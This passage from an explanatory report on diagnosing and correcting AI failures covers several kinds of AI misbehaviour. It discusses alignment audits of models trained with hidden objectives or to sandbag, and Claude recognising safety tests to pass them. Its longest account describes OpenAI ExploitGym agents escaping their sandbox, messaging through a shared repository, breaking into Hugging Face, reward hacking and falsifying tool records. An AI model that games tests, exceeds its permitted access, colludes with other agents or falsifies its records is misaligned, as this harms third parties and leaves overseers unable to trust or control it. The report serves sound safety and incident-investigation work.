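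Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind took a position between these two in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they announced that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because progress had disappointed them. They list self-repair among the obstacles, since it prevents researchers from getting clean information by changing parts of a model. They don't want ambitious work to stop, but consider it one bet among several. They want researchers to judge every method by whether it helps with a concrete task.

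Nanda and his colleagues take their main example from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but it had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found that direction by comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and his colleagues conclude that a very incomplete understanding can be enough to solve a practical problem. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Nanda also argued for including probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, in a portfolio of methods.

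Some readers objected that researchers who demand a practical payoff within ten years may miss discoveries whose uses nobody can foresee. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to getting a better score on a chosen metric, but someone tracing an error can pursue both. If removing a direction stops the wrong refunds and leaves the correct ones alone, the shop has a possible remedy and some evidence about the cause. But a method can do well on a test without solving the underlying problem. Google DeepMind's researchers recognise this danger and give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly state an intention to lie. It could get a perfect score on a test made up of such cases and still miss a model that deceives people without writing down its plan.

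## How well whole investigations work

Most published tests measure one tracing method at a time, but a real investigator has to choose between methods, work to a deadline and decide when the evidence is good enough to act on. Researchers can test a whole investigation with an exercise they call an audit, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

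### Audits of models with planted faults

The best-known audit is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. They started from the network behind Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained it to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that score answers during training. It learned about a list of invented quirks in these reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, and exploited them even when this made its answers worse.

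Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, used sparse autoencoders to look for relevant features, and tried prompts that might draw the behaviour out. The fourth team could only send the model messages, which is all the shop can do with its rented model, and it failed. Access clearly mattered, but no team had only the weights or only the data, so the result can't show which mattered more.

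In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the test many times. They made 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or concealing a political loyalty. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It made 16 attempts at each version, with ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess was enough.

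The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with its best tool. The tool had another model write many varied pieces of text, which the audited model then continued outside the usual conversation format. The benefit came from the other model's help, since the agent did no better than with conversation when it had to write the pieces itself.

Tools that read or changed the activations did worse than the best prompting tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, the activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models, and steering the model towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. Some of these tools had produced good evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone. But the agent often neglected a tool, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or failed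 to turn evidence into a hypothesis, so a stronger agent might do better.

Results depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. The best tool worked in over 80% of attempts on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but gave much smaller gains on models trained on example conversations. A fault that comes from ratings or rewards, with no document describing it, is probably closer to the harder case of models trained on conversations.

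### When some of the models are innocent

Every model in those two tests had something wrong with it, so an investigator couldn't falsely accuse an innocent one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models. One team prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test, and three that didn't. It gave the innocent models odd habits that might look suspicious. Another team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

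The investigators first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and running classifiers on the activations. They judged one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three innocent models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they identified the sandbagger they had missed, but they still judged only two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by accusing every model.

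The sandbagging was easier to remove than to confirm. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

| Audit | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, three teams | Weights and training data | All three succeeded |
| Hidden objective, one team | Conversation only | Failed |
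| AuditBench, AI agent | Conversation only | 35.5% of attempts |
| AuditBench, AI agent | Conversation and the best prompting tool | 58.0% of attempts |
| Sandbagging, first phase | Prompts and activations | 1 of 5 models judged correctly |
| Sandbagging, second phase | The same, and training | 2 of 5 models judged correctly |

Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and so few models can't give a reliable detection rate. The investigators in all these audits also had no visible failure to start from, whereas real investigations usually do. But most of the investigators only had to name the behaviour, not explain its cause.

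### Three short post-mortems

Developers sometimes publish their own explanations after a public failure. Three from 2025 found causes at different levels.

| Investigation | Symptom | Level of the cause | Main evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Excessive flattery | Training rewards | The list of changes in the update | Withdrawal began 3 days after release; full explanation after 7 |
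| Anthropic, Claude | Worse answers and stray foreign characters | Ordinary software | Engineers reproduced faults and reversed changes | About a month from the first fault to its correction |
| xAI, Grok | Antisemitic posts | Instructions in the prompt | Experiments that removed instructions | Faulty instructions live for 16 hours; explanation 4 days later |

OpenAI finished releasing its update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Going back to the earlier version showed that the update was responsible, but not which part of it. OpenAI suspected a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. This explanation is plausible but has not been confirmed, because no one has published an experiment that retrained the model with one change removed. Some testers had felt before the release that the model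 was slightly off, but the measured results looked good and OpenAI went ahead.

Anthropic's investigation took longer because three faults overlapped. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after an unrelated change to how the company distributed requests among its servers. The other two were a bad server setting and a compiler error that could make the program drop the most likely token. Users therefore complained of different symptoms at different times. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

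xAI had the easiest experiment to run. An update had brought back old instructions that told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about causing offence. The company removed instructions and tested the results to find which ones mattered, a counterfactual test that takes minutes instead of the weeks that retraining might take. But xAI said that the fault was independent of the language model, which is where its explanation stops too early. Another model might have refused to write such posts under the same instructions.

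### The attack on Hugging Face

The most thoroughly documented investigation so far concerns agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a known weakness in a program, which it must exploit to retrieve a secret. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Many got around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

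OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each published an account on 26 August. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings in OpenAI's technical report. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The accounts report that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI hadn't planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

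Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, and only because agents had also attacked OpenAI's systems, which played no part in the break-in. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had seen the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The match between these independent records is strong evidence, and it settled who was responsible within about a day of the alert.

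### Following the chain backwards

OpenAI worked back from the attack and found that its agents had been misusing the same internal service for months. The service was a repository they could install approved software from. Because all the agents shared it, they could also leave one another messages there.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None until the alert on 19 July |
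| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | None |
| 5 July | After the repository failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access | They rebuilt the repository and blocked the known routes; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the repository as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
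| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the repository | An internal team observed some of this |
| 12–13 May | Agents left notes asking for a missing file, and others added their own | None recorded |
| 8 May | An agent with a blocked training task tried to get out through the repository | None recorded |

The task on 8 May was to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online documents, which the agent couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't intended to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way to complete it, failed to reach the internet, and happened to leave a file in the repository. Four days later, another agent with a missing file realised it could ask other agents for help by leaving a note.

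The spreadsheet task probably fails the counterfactual test for being the source. Removing it would have changed little, because blocked tasks and a shared repository kept producing the same behaviour. The agent on 12 May had its own blocked task and its own reason to leave a note. OpenAI's timeline also lists a file that agents wrote to the repository on 20 April, before either task.

The same is true of the July message board. METR found that agents had set up another board about five hours before the main one, and that the main board's founder didn't know about it. If that founder had never run, other agents would very likely have set up a board in its place. As with the three attention heads in the shop's model, there were several causes that were each enough on their own, but on a much larger scale.

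The warnings of 27 June and 5 July are more useful places to look for a correction. The first came two weeks before the break-in, when responders already knew that agents were using the repository to communicate. OpenAI did act on 5 July, but it treated the problem mainly as a weakness in the repository. It closed the routes it knew about, but agents found another within two days of the restart. The company writes that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood how significant the messages were, and concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

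### The contributing causes

OpenAI describes several causes rather than a single root cause: a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in, along with safeguards that were missing during the tests. Its evidence is better for some of these causes than for others.

| Contributing cause | OpenAI's evidence | A stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the task as intended | Cheating became more common during training | Train again without rewarding the cheating |
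| Trained persistence | Agents allowed to reason for longer joined the message board more often | Train a less persistent version and give it the same tasks |
| Communication between agents | Serious unauthorised exchanges increased sharply during training | Give each agent its own repository |
| Absent safeguards | Adding production instructions and software cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by more than 100 times | Repeat the whole July test with them in place |

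In one example of reward hacking, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training procedure rewarded the result. OpenAI found many such cases by going back through the models' written reasoning. These cases show that training rewarded the behaviour and that the behaviour spread, so the rewards probably contributed to the July attack. Only retraining could show how much of the attack they explain.

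The communication may have begun as behavior OpenAI wanted. OpenAI trains models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to tasks where the tool was switched off. The research model also trained during the weeks when the first message board existed, so some of its training runs may have rewarded agents for using the board.

The evidence on safeguards comes closest to a counterfactual test, because OpenAI changed the instructions and software around a model and measured the difference. But the experiments were preliminary and may not have used the model that led the attack, since OpenAI stopped running that model on 25 July. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It expanded that monitoring after studying the incident, so this is weak evidence that the monitoring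 would catch the next one.

The effect of impossible tasks is easier to measure. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Comparing the rates for unsolved and solved tasks gives

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents probably also spent longer on the tasks they couldn't solve, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the difference came from the tasks being impossible and how much from the extra time.

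According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks can't be solved through the intended weakness. This is higher than OpenAI's figure of 22%, perhaps because agents had passed some of those tasks in unintended ways. METR found that the agents who first looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its own task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message.

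Even this much explanation isn't always available. In October 2026, OpenAI described other cases for which it had no "satisfying explanation".

### Two accounts of what the agents wanted

OpenAI writes in its report that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find or steal solutions to their tasks, but METR concludes in its report that they were mostly trying to learn how the test would score them.

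According to METR, the agents worked out how to produce the secret answers within hours of setting up the message board. They kept searching because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their trajectories and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

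To test why agents joined the attack, METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in its busiest hour. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for around 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' trajectories for roughly 30%. METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and the motives often overlapped. Still, unlike OpenAI's account, METR's explains why agents that already had the answers carried on.

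The difference affects which correction to choose. Hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that are looking for the scorer. Telling them truthfully that nobody would check their methods might have prevented the attack, but it would also have encouraged them to cheat. Removing the impossible tasks addresses both motives, although agents might still cheat on difficult but possible tasks.

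### What METR was able to examine

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed about nine researchers and examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. They also had about 1,300 trajectories, including the agents' written reasoning.

The team got most of the trajectories only on its last visit. Until then it had worked with about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To see what was missing, the team took random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 trajectories, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The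 team could then find the exact action behind 93 of 100 newly sampled messages.

This check is worth copying because a search for known signs of a fault tends to return trajectories that fit what investigators already believe, and they can't tell from those trajectories how many others the search missed. The messages gave investigators a separate record to compare the trajectories with.

Most trajectories lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the team had to estimate the times of individual actions from clues in the text. When they tested these estimates against 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. They also couldn't explain why many of the agents, including those leading the attack, stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

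The team couldn't run the main model, which was the most serious limit on its investigation. OpenAI had cut off access to the model after the attack, even for its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could replay a trajectory with one thing changed. The team could read the reasons the agents had written down but couldn't test whether those were the real ones.

### Falsified records

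On the last visit, the investigators discovered that agents had falsified parts of the evidence. At least 96 trajectories, roughly 7%, contained tool results that didn't match what had happened. The agents did this to deceive a scorer they believed existed, and METR found no sign that they were trying to deceive human investigators in this way.

All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious trials, and they don't seem to have affected its main conclusions. The count is probably too low, because the automated search missed at least one case the team already knew about, and a more careful falsification would be harder to find. Many agents also tried to change the record of earlier actions, but METR saw no attempt succeed.

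OpenAI's and METR's reports appear to conflict. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but METR says that agents altered outputs in the trajectories OpenAI gave it. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Anyone who relies on such records needs to know which log they came from.

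The chain of thought may have been more trustworthy than the rest of the record. The agents seemed uninterested in altering it and often stated openly that they were cheating. Written reasoning can leave out the real cause, but here it revealed actions that were misreported elsewhere in the record.

### AI agents as investigators

Many of the trajectories were several million tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, and more than 30 working years to read 1,300 trajectories of even that length. The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

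These agents made errors that the team sometimes didn't notice for a while. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a graph. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of trajectories. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often hard to follow, and METR expects it contains other errors nobody has caught. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

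The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent description. The agent analyzing this did not make clear that it was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the action. METR found no evidence that the analysis agents were lying, but says it might not have been able to tell.

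Using another company's model would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI might not have allowed its trajectories to be shared outside the company. As an easier safeguard, METR could have planted known events in the records and measured what share the analysis agents missed. Investigators have good reason to measure this before they trust the results, because automated methods often miss the mistaken step in long runs.

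### The dispute over scope

OpenAI set the period for the investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and how they had reasoned. The questions excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned corrections were adequate. Nearly all the evidence the team saw dated from 7 July or later, so the account of what responders knew on 27 June and 5 July comes only from OpenAI.

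The obvious criticism is that outsiders couldn't examine the questions most likely to embarrass the company. METR had earlier said that a good investigation would cover whether an incident was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour had developed, but this one covered neither. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning. In aviation, by contrast, an independent authority decides the scope of an investigation.

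METR depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says these concerns influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. It took no payment apart from the computing credits, and it says OpenAI removed nothing else important to those conclusions except where the report notes it.

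The history of the investigation partly supports this defence. METR asked for more complete data after its first visit, and OpenAI at first chose to go ahead without providing it. OpenAI supplied the larger set after the team warned in its draft that important events might be missing, and that set revealed the falsified records. A less cooperative company could have refused, and METR could not have forced it to share the data.

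## Correcting the fault and checking the correction

Once a likely cause is known, two jobs remain. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* separates correcting the run in progress from making sure the agent doesn't repeat the mistake. For the shop, the first would mean stopping the £240 payment, and the second could mean making any of the changes in the table.

| What changes | What somebody has to know first | How soon it can work | How it tends to fail |
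|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or tools | Which behaviour is wrong, or which part of the software allows it | Minutes to hours | The model ignores the instruction, or the same confusion does harm elsewhere |
| The agent's stored lessons | What went wrong in an earlier run | The next run | The lesson distracts the agent when it doesn't apply |
| Activations (steering) | A direction that carries the fault | Minutes, once somebody has the direction | Correct answers use the same direction |
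| Selected weights (model editing) | The input that triggers the fault and the right output for it | Minutes | Similar inputs change too, and related facts don't |
| Most or all of the weights (training) | How to measure the fault | Hours to weeks | The measured fault shrinks and something unmeasured gets worse |

### Repairing a failed run or simply trying again

Suppose an agent solves a certain task in 30% of attempts. After a failure, three more attempts will include at least one success 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time, even without any diagnosis. If a repair method uses several attempts, it must therefore succeed more often than the same number of plain retries to show that its diagnosis helped.

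Two 2025 papers reported sizeable gains from targeted feedback. *AgentDebug* looks for the root-cause error in a failed run and gives the agent corrective feedback about it. Success on household, web-shopping and general assistant tasks rose by a relative 26%, which would take an agent from 40% to about 50%. *AgenTracer* gave its diagnoses to three multi-agent systems over three rounds, and their results improved by 4.8–14.2%. Feedback from an older method, CRITIC, made one of these systems worse. AgenTracer was compared with two other feedback methods but not with plain retries, so the comparison shows that some feedback works better than other feedback, but not whether feedback works better than retrying.

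Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, made that comparison. They ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failures. Their own method uses rules and a language model to check each step for four symptoms: breaking a constraint, repeating work without progress, leaving an error unresolved, and acting against the agent's plan. When a step looks suspicious enough, the method replays the recorded run up to that point, adds an instruction that addresses the symptom, and lets the agents continue.

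| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole task again | 3 | 6.9% |
| Run it again after the system reflects on its failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Run it again with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step, with an instruction for the symptom | 1 | 20.1% |

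One targeted intervention repaired nearly three times as many failures as three complete retries, while general reflection and criticism did no better than retrying. This is good evidence that information about the failed step helps, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right step, because the interventions at random steps also lacked the specific instruction. Nearly four in five failures remained after the targeted intervention. *DoVer* (2025), which also tests a suspected cause by changing it and rerunning, recovered 18% and 28% of failures on two sets of tasks.

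A right answer doesn't prove that a repair worked. One task was to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents failed because the pages they read didn't contain the weather records. In a plain rerun they gave the accepted answer, 30%, but they still had no records and admitted to relying on general historical patterns. With two feedback methods, the agents reported that they couldn't determine the rate, which was more honest but counted as a failure.

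Stepping in too readily can also do damage. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested a critic that interrupted agents while they were still working. In one set of question-answering runs, the interruptions rescued 7 runs and spoiled 11 that would otherwise have succeeded. One agent immediately gave the right Cantonese slang term, "Gweilo", but after three interruptions changed its answer to Chinese characters, although the question required the English form. This risk applies to a monitor that watches live refunds, but not to an investigator who repairs a run that has already failed.

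### Choosing the place and testing with the right agent

Sometimes it is better to abandon a run than to repair it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a programming agent from many points in 47 failed runs, much as the investigator did with the agent that miscounted returned coats. They then found the first step at which

(success rate of a fresh start with the remaining steps) − (success rate of carrying on) ≥ 0.10

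Starting over at that step raised the expected success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%. That estimate assumes the rule never abandons a run that would have succeeded. In 240 real restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, a little below the predicted 45% but well above the 26% for continuing.

Restarting at the step that a language model labelled as the first mistake lowered the expected success rate by 0.03–0.08. At two-thirds of the labelled steps that Shen and colleagues tested, the agent's chance of success didn't fall. The two newest judges also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs, so a system that followed them would discard good work. In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success declined over many steps, and repairing any one step could have recovered only part of the loss.

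This measurement is impractical for rescuing a single task because it took an average of 331 continuations per failed run. An agent with a reasonable chance of success would finish the task long before that by trying again. The measurement is more useful as a standard for judging quicker methods.

The best repair also depends on which agent has to finish the task. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) tested replacement actions by having the same agent finish the task with and without each one. In one run in a simulated household, going to the fridge was the best repair at step 0 for a small model and at step 20 for a larger one. The larger model didn't need help at step 0 because it already succeeded from there.

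People often have a stronger model choose the repair, but this can lead to worse repairs. When Liao and Liang used reruns by a larger model to choose repairs for a smaller one, the smaller model's success rate was 0.25 lower than when they used its own reruns. Twenty reruns by the larger model were no more useful for choosing a repair than two by the smaller model. The loss was only 0.07 (in reward) in a simulated online shop, and 0.03 on a customer-service benchmark where the choice of repair made little difference. If the shop runs a cheap model, it should still test repairs on that model.

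Their results also show more clearly that the location of a repair matters. In 30 household failures, chosen because some repair was known to help, the best replacement was nearly always the action that a planning program with full knowledge of the house recommended. But the best available gain in the success rate differed by 0.51, on average, between the three places where they tried repairs. The best place was not reliably the earliest one, and a judge that read the log often missed it.

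### Instructions, tools and stored lessons

The shop's quickest lasting fix would be to add a line to the agent's instructions, such as "An active account is not a membership." This requires no access to the model's weights, and the shop could remove the line just as quickly. But it works only if the agent follows it. *SCOPE* (2025) describes over 70 cases in which agents misused a tool even though the error message listed the valid ways to use it. Some agents acknowledged the error and then repeated the same action. A membership check in the payment tool would work even if the agent ignored its instructions.

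Knowing which part of the software is faulty helps a lot in correcting it. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about a shop's database by writing short programs. The agent has an editable guide and a set of helper functions, for example to filter orders by date. The researchers planted bugs that cut its accuracy from 59% to 35%. When a model could rewrite everything, 186 of 357 working rewrites reproduced the faulty agent exactly. When the researchers restricted the model to the faulty part and supplied relevant failures, its edits corrected 90% of the answers that the bug had made wrong. When they supplied failures from an unrelated group of questions instead, its edits corrected 26%.

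The researchers supplied the location, so the 90% is what a repair can achieve after a perfect diagnosis. Even then, the edits made about 5% of the previously correct answers wrong. At the shop, that could mean one new error for every twenty refunds the agent used to handle properly.

Agents can also keep written lessons from earlier failures and read them before later tasks. This needs only a plausible account of what went wrong, and it takes effect in the next run. The difficulty is that most tasks don't involve the old mistake. If q is the share of tasks in which the mistake would arise, then

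average effect of a lesson = q × help − (1 − q) × harm

Suppose the confusion over membership would arise in 5% of conversations. A lesson raises success in those by 30 percentage points, but distracts the agent in the others and lowers success there by 2 points. The average effect is 0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 2 = −0.4 points. *Sentry* (2026) found that, on average, stored lessons did more harm when the failure was absent than good when it occurred. It attributes part of the problem to timing, since the usual methods choose lessons before a task starts and keep them in the agent's context throughout.

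The shop could instead show the lesson only when the agent opens a customer record. But fixed triggers also have errors. In an example from *Sentry*, a web page that doesn't change after a click can mean either that an agent is stuck or that it has correctly selected an option.

Lessons also accumulate. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) calculated that the failed runs and reflections from 165 general assistant tasks would be more than ten times as long as the text its model could process at once. The paper compares retries, stored reflections and weight updates. Its own method, Self-Direction, raised accuracy from 38.8% to 55.8%. Short lessons take little space, but somebody has to decide which ones to keep.

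### Steering the activations

Steering, which OpenAI used to test the toxic persona feature, can also serve as a remedy. For each token, the program calculates

new activations = old activations − s × u

Here u is a direction of length 1 and s is the size of the change. The remedy requires a direction that represents the fault, which may come from comparing two prompts or from a feature that an investigator has already tested. The change takes effect at once, and the operator can switch it off.

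Subtracting a direction can cause new errors, because a direction usually represents a concept rather than a specific mistake. Suppose the membership direction has a strength of 3 for the customer with the coat and 4 for a real member. Subtracting 3 lowers these to 0 and 1, so the agent may start to refuse people who are entitled to a refund. Removing the direction completely would erase this difference between the two customers. Suppressing the known-answer features in Claude 3.5 Haiku had a similar drawback.

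Steering only at the words "account: active" would be safer than steering throughout the conversation. It could still fail if later layers compensate for the change, or if the model can reach the same answer another way. Steering seems best suited to faults that are wrong wherever they appear, such as the toxic persona in GPT-4o, and to suppressing a fault while the developer prepares a more permanent fix.

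A developer can also build the removal of a direction into the weights. If W is a matrix whose output contains the unwanted direction, the replacement is

W′ = W − u uᵀW

The output of W′ then has no component along u. This avoids the extra step on every token, but the correction can no longer be switched off.

### Editing one association in the weights

Model editing is meant to change a single fact or behaviour without affecting the rest of the model. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022 together with causal tracing. It treats one matrix, W, in a layer's block of neurons as a lookup table. The activations that represent a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, form a list of numbers called the key, k. W turns the key into another list, the value Wk, which gives later layers information about the subject.

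To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME first searches for a new value, v*, that produces the answer "Rome". It then changes W so that the old key gives the new value. The change follows from these steps:

1. Let δ = v* − Wk be the required change in the value. ROME adds a matrix D to W, so D must satisfy Dk = δ.
2. Many matrices do this. ROME chooses the one that disturbs other keys least, meaning the one with the smallest average of |Dx|² over keys x from a large sample of text.
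3. That average depends on the sample only through C, the average of xxᵀ. This is the covariance matrix of the keys, and it records which neurons tend to be active together.
4. Each row d of D can be found separately, by making dᵀCd as small as possible while dᵀk equals the matching entry of δ. At the minimum, Cd is a multiple of k. So d is a multiple of C⁻¹k, and the requirement on dᵀk fixes the multiple.

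The result is

D = δ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every row of D is a multiple of the same list of numbers, which is why mathematicians call it a rank-one change. For any other key x, the output changes by

Dx = δ × (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and both keys have length 1. The fraction is then kᵀx, the cosine of the angle between the keys. If the cosine is 0.6, the output for x changes by 60% as much as the output for the edited key, k. For example, if k represents an active account and x represents a paid membership, an edit that lowers the membership score by 5 points for k lowers it by 3 points for x.

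The covariance matrix can reduce this spillover for common inputs. In this example, k = (1, 0), x = (0.6, 0.8), and keys like x are so common that C = I + 4xxᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. The table compares the two cases and adds a third, rarer key, (0.8, −0.6).

| Key | Cosine to the edited key | Share of the change if C = I | Share if keys like x are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited key, k | 1 | 100% | 100% |
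| The common key, x | 0.6 | 60% | 17% |
| The rare key | 0.8 | 80% | 112% |

The common key is much better protected, but the rare one now changes more than the key someone meant to edit. An editor who checks only common cases could miss the damage.

The formula also shows why editing a fact doesn't reliably update the facts that follow from it. The change spreads to keys that resemble k, whether or not they are logically connected to the edited fact. A question about famous towers in Paris may use the key for Paris, which the edit barely affects, so the model could still list the Eiffel Tower. Cohen and colleagues tested such ripple effects in 2023 and found that editing methods at the time often failed to change related facts consistently.

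### Whether the location of a fact tells you where to edit

ROME was designed on the assumption that causal tracing shows where a fact is stored and so where to change it. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this by editing other layers as well. They could change facts by editing weights where tracing hadn't located them. For the basic task of replacing a stored fact, the tracing results didn't help identify the best layer to edit.

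They also tried variants of the task, such as erasing a fact or amplifying it. In one variant, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer to edit still predicted success far better.

This finding makes sense because tracing shows where information passes on its way to an answer, while an edit can override that information at a later point or change it at an earlier one. Tracing can still help explain an error, but the explanation and the edit need separate tests.

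Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI successfully steered GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature it had located, but its retraining remedy didn't require choosing a layer.

### Realistic tests and repeated edits

The usual tests made model editing look almost solved. Before the model produces each word of an answer, these tests give it the correct preceding words, so an early mistake can't spoil the rest. In ordinary use, a model continues from its own words. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual tests with ones that work this way. The scores below are for Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on the QAEdit benchmark. Each edit started from the original model.

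| Method | Usual test, same question | Realistic test, same question | Realistic test, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M, a form of fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| ROME | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| MEMIT, a successor to ROME | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| MEND, which trains a second network to make edits | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under realistic testing, ROME corrected the answer to the original question in 59% of cases and to a reworded version in 41%. FT-M did slightly better than ROME in every column. ROME's lower score on reworded questions is a practical problem for the shop, because customers don't all ask for a refund in the same words.

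Repeated edits interfere with one another. If a second edit's key has a cosine of 0.6 with the first's, and the covariance matrix is the identity, the first subject receives 60% of the second change and may lose its corrected answer. Edits also affect unrelated facts. Two random keys in a layer with 10,000 neurons have a typical cosine of about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The effects of 1,000 equally large edits in random directions add up to about √1,000 × 0.01 = 0.32, so an unrelated input receives a change nearly a third the size of a full edit's. Real keys overlap more than random ones. *The Mirage of Model Editing* also tested sequential edits and found that the methods failed drastically by 1,000 edits.

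Model editing may still be suitable for correcting one urgent fact with a narrow set of uses, but it is a poor way to maintain a model that needs new corrections every week.

### Retraining, with AI agents as the researchers

Training can correct a fault without anyone knowing where it is, as long as somebody can measure it. In August 2026, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme tested how far AI agents could do this work themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small open models:

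- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty
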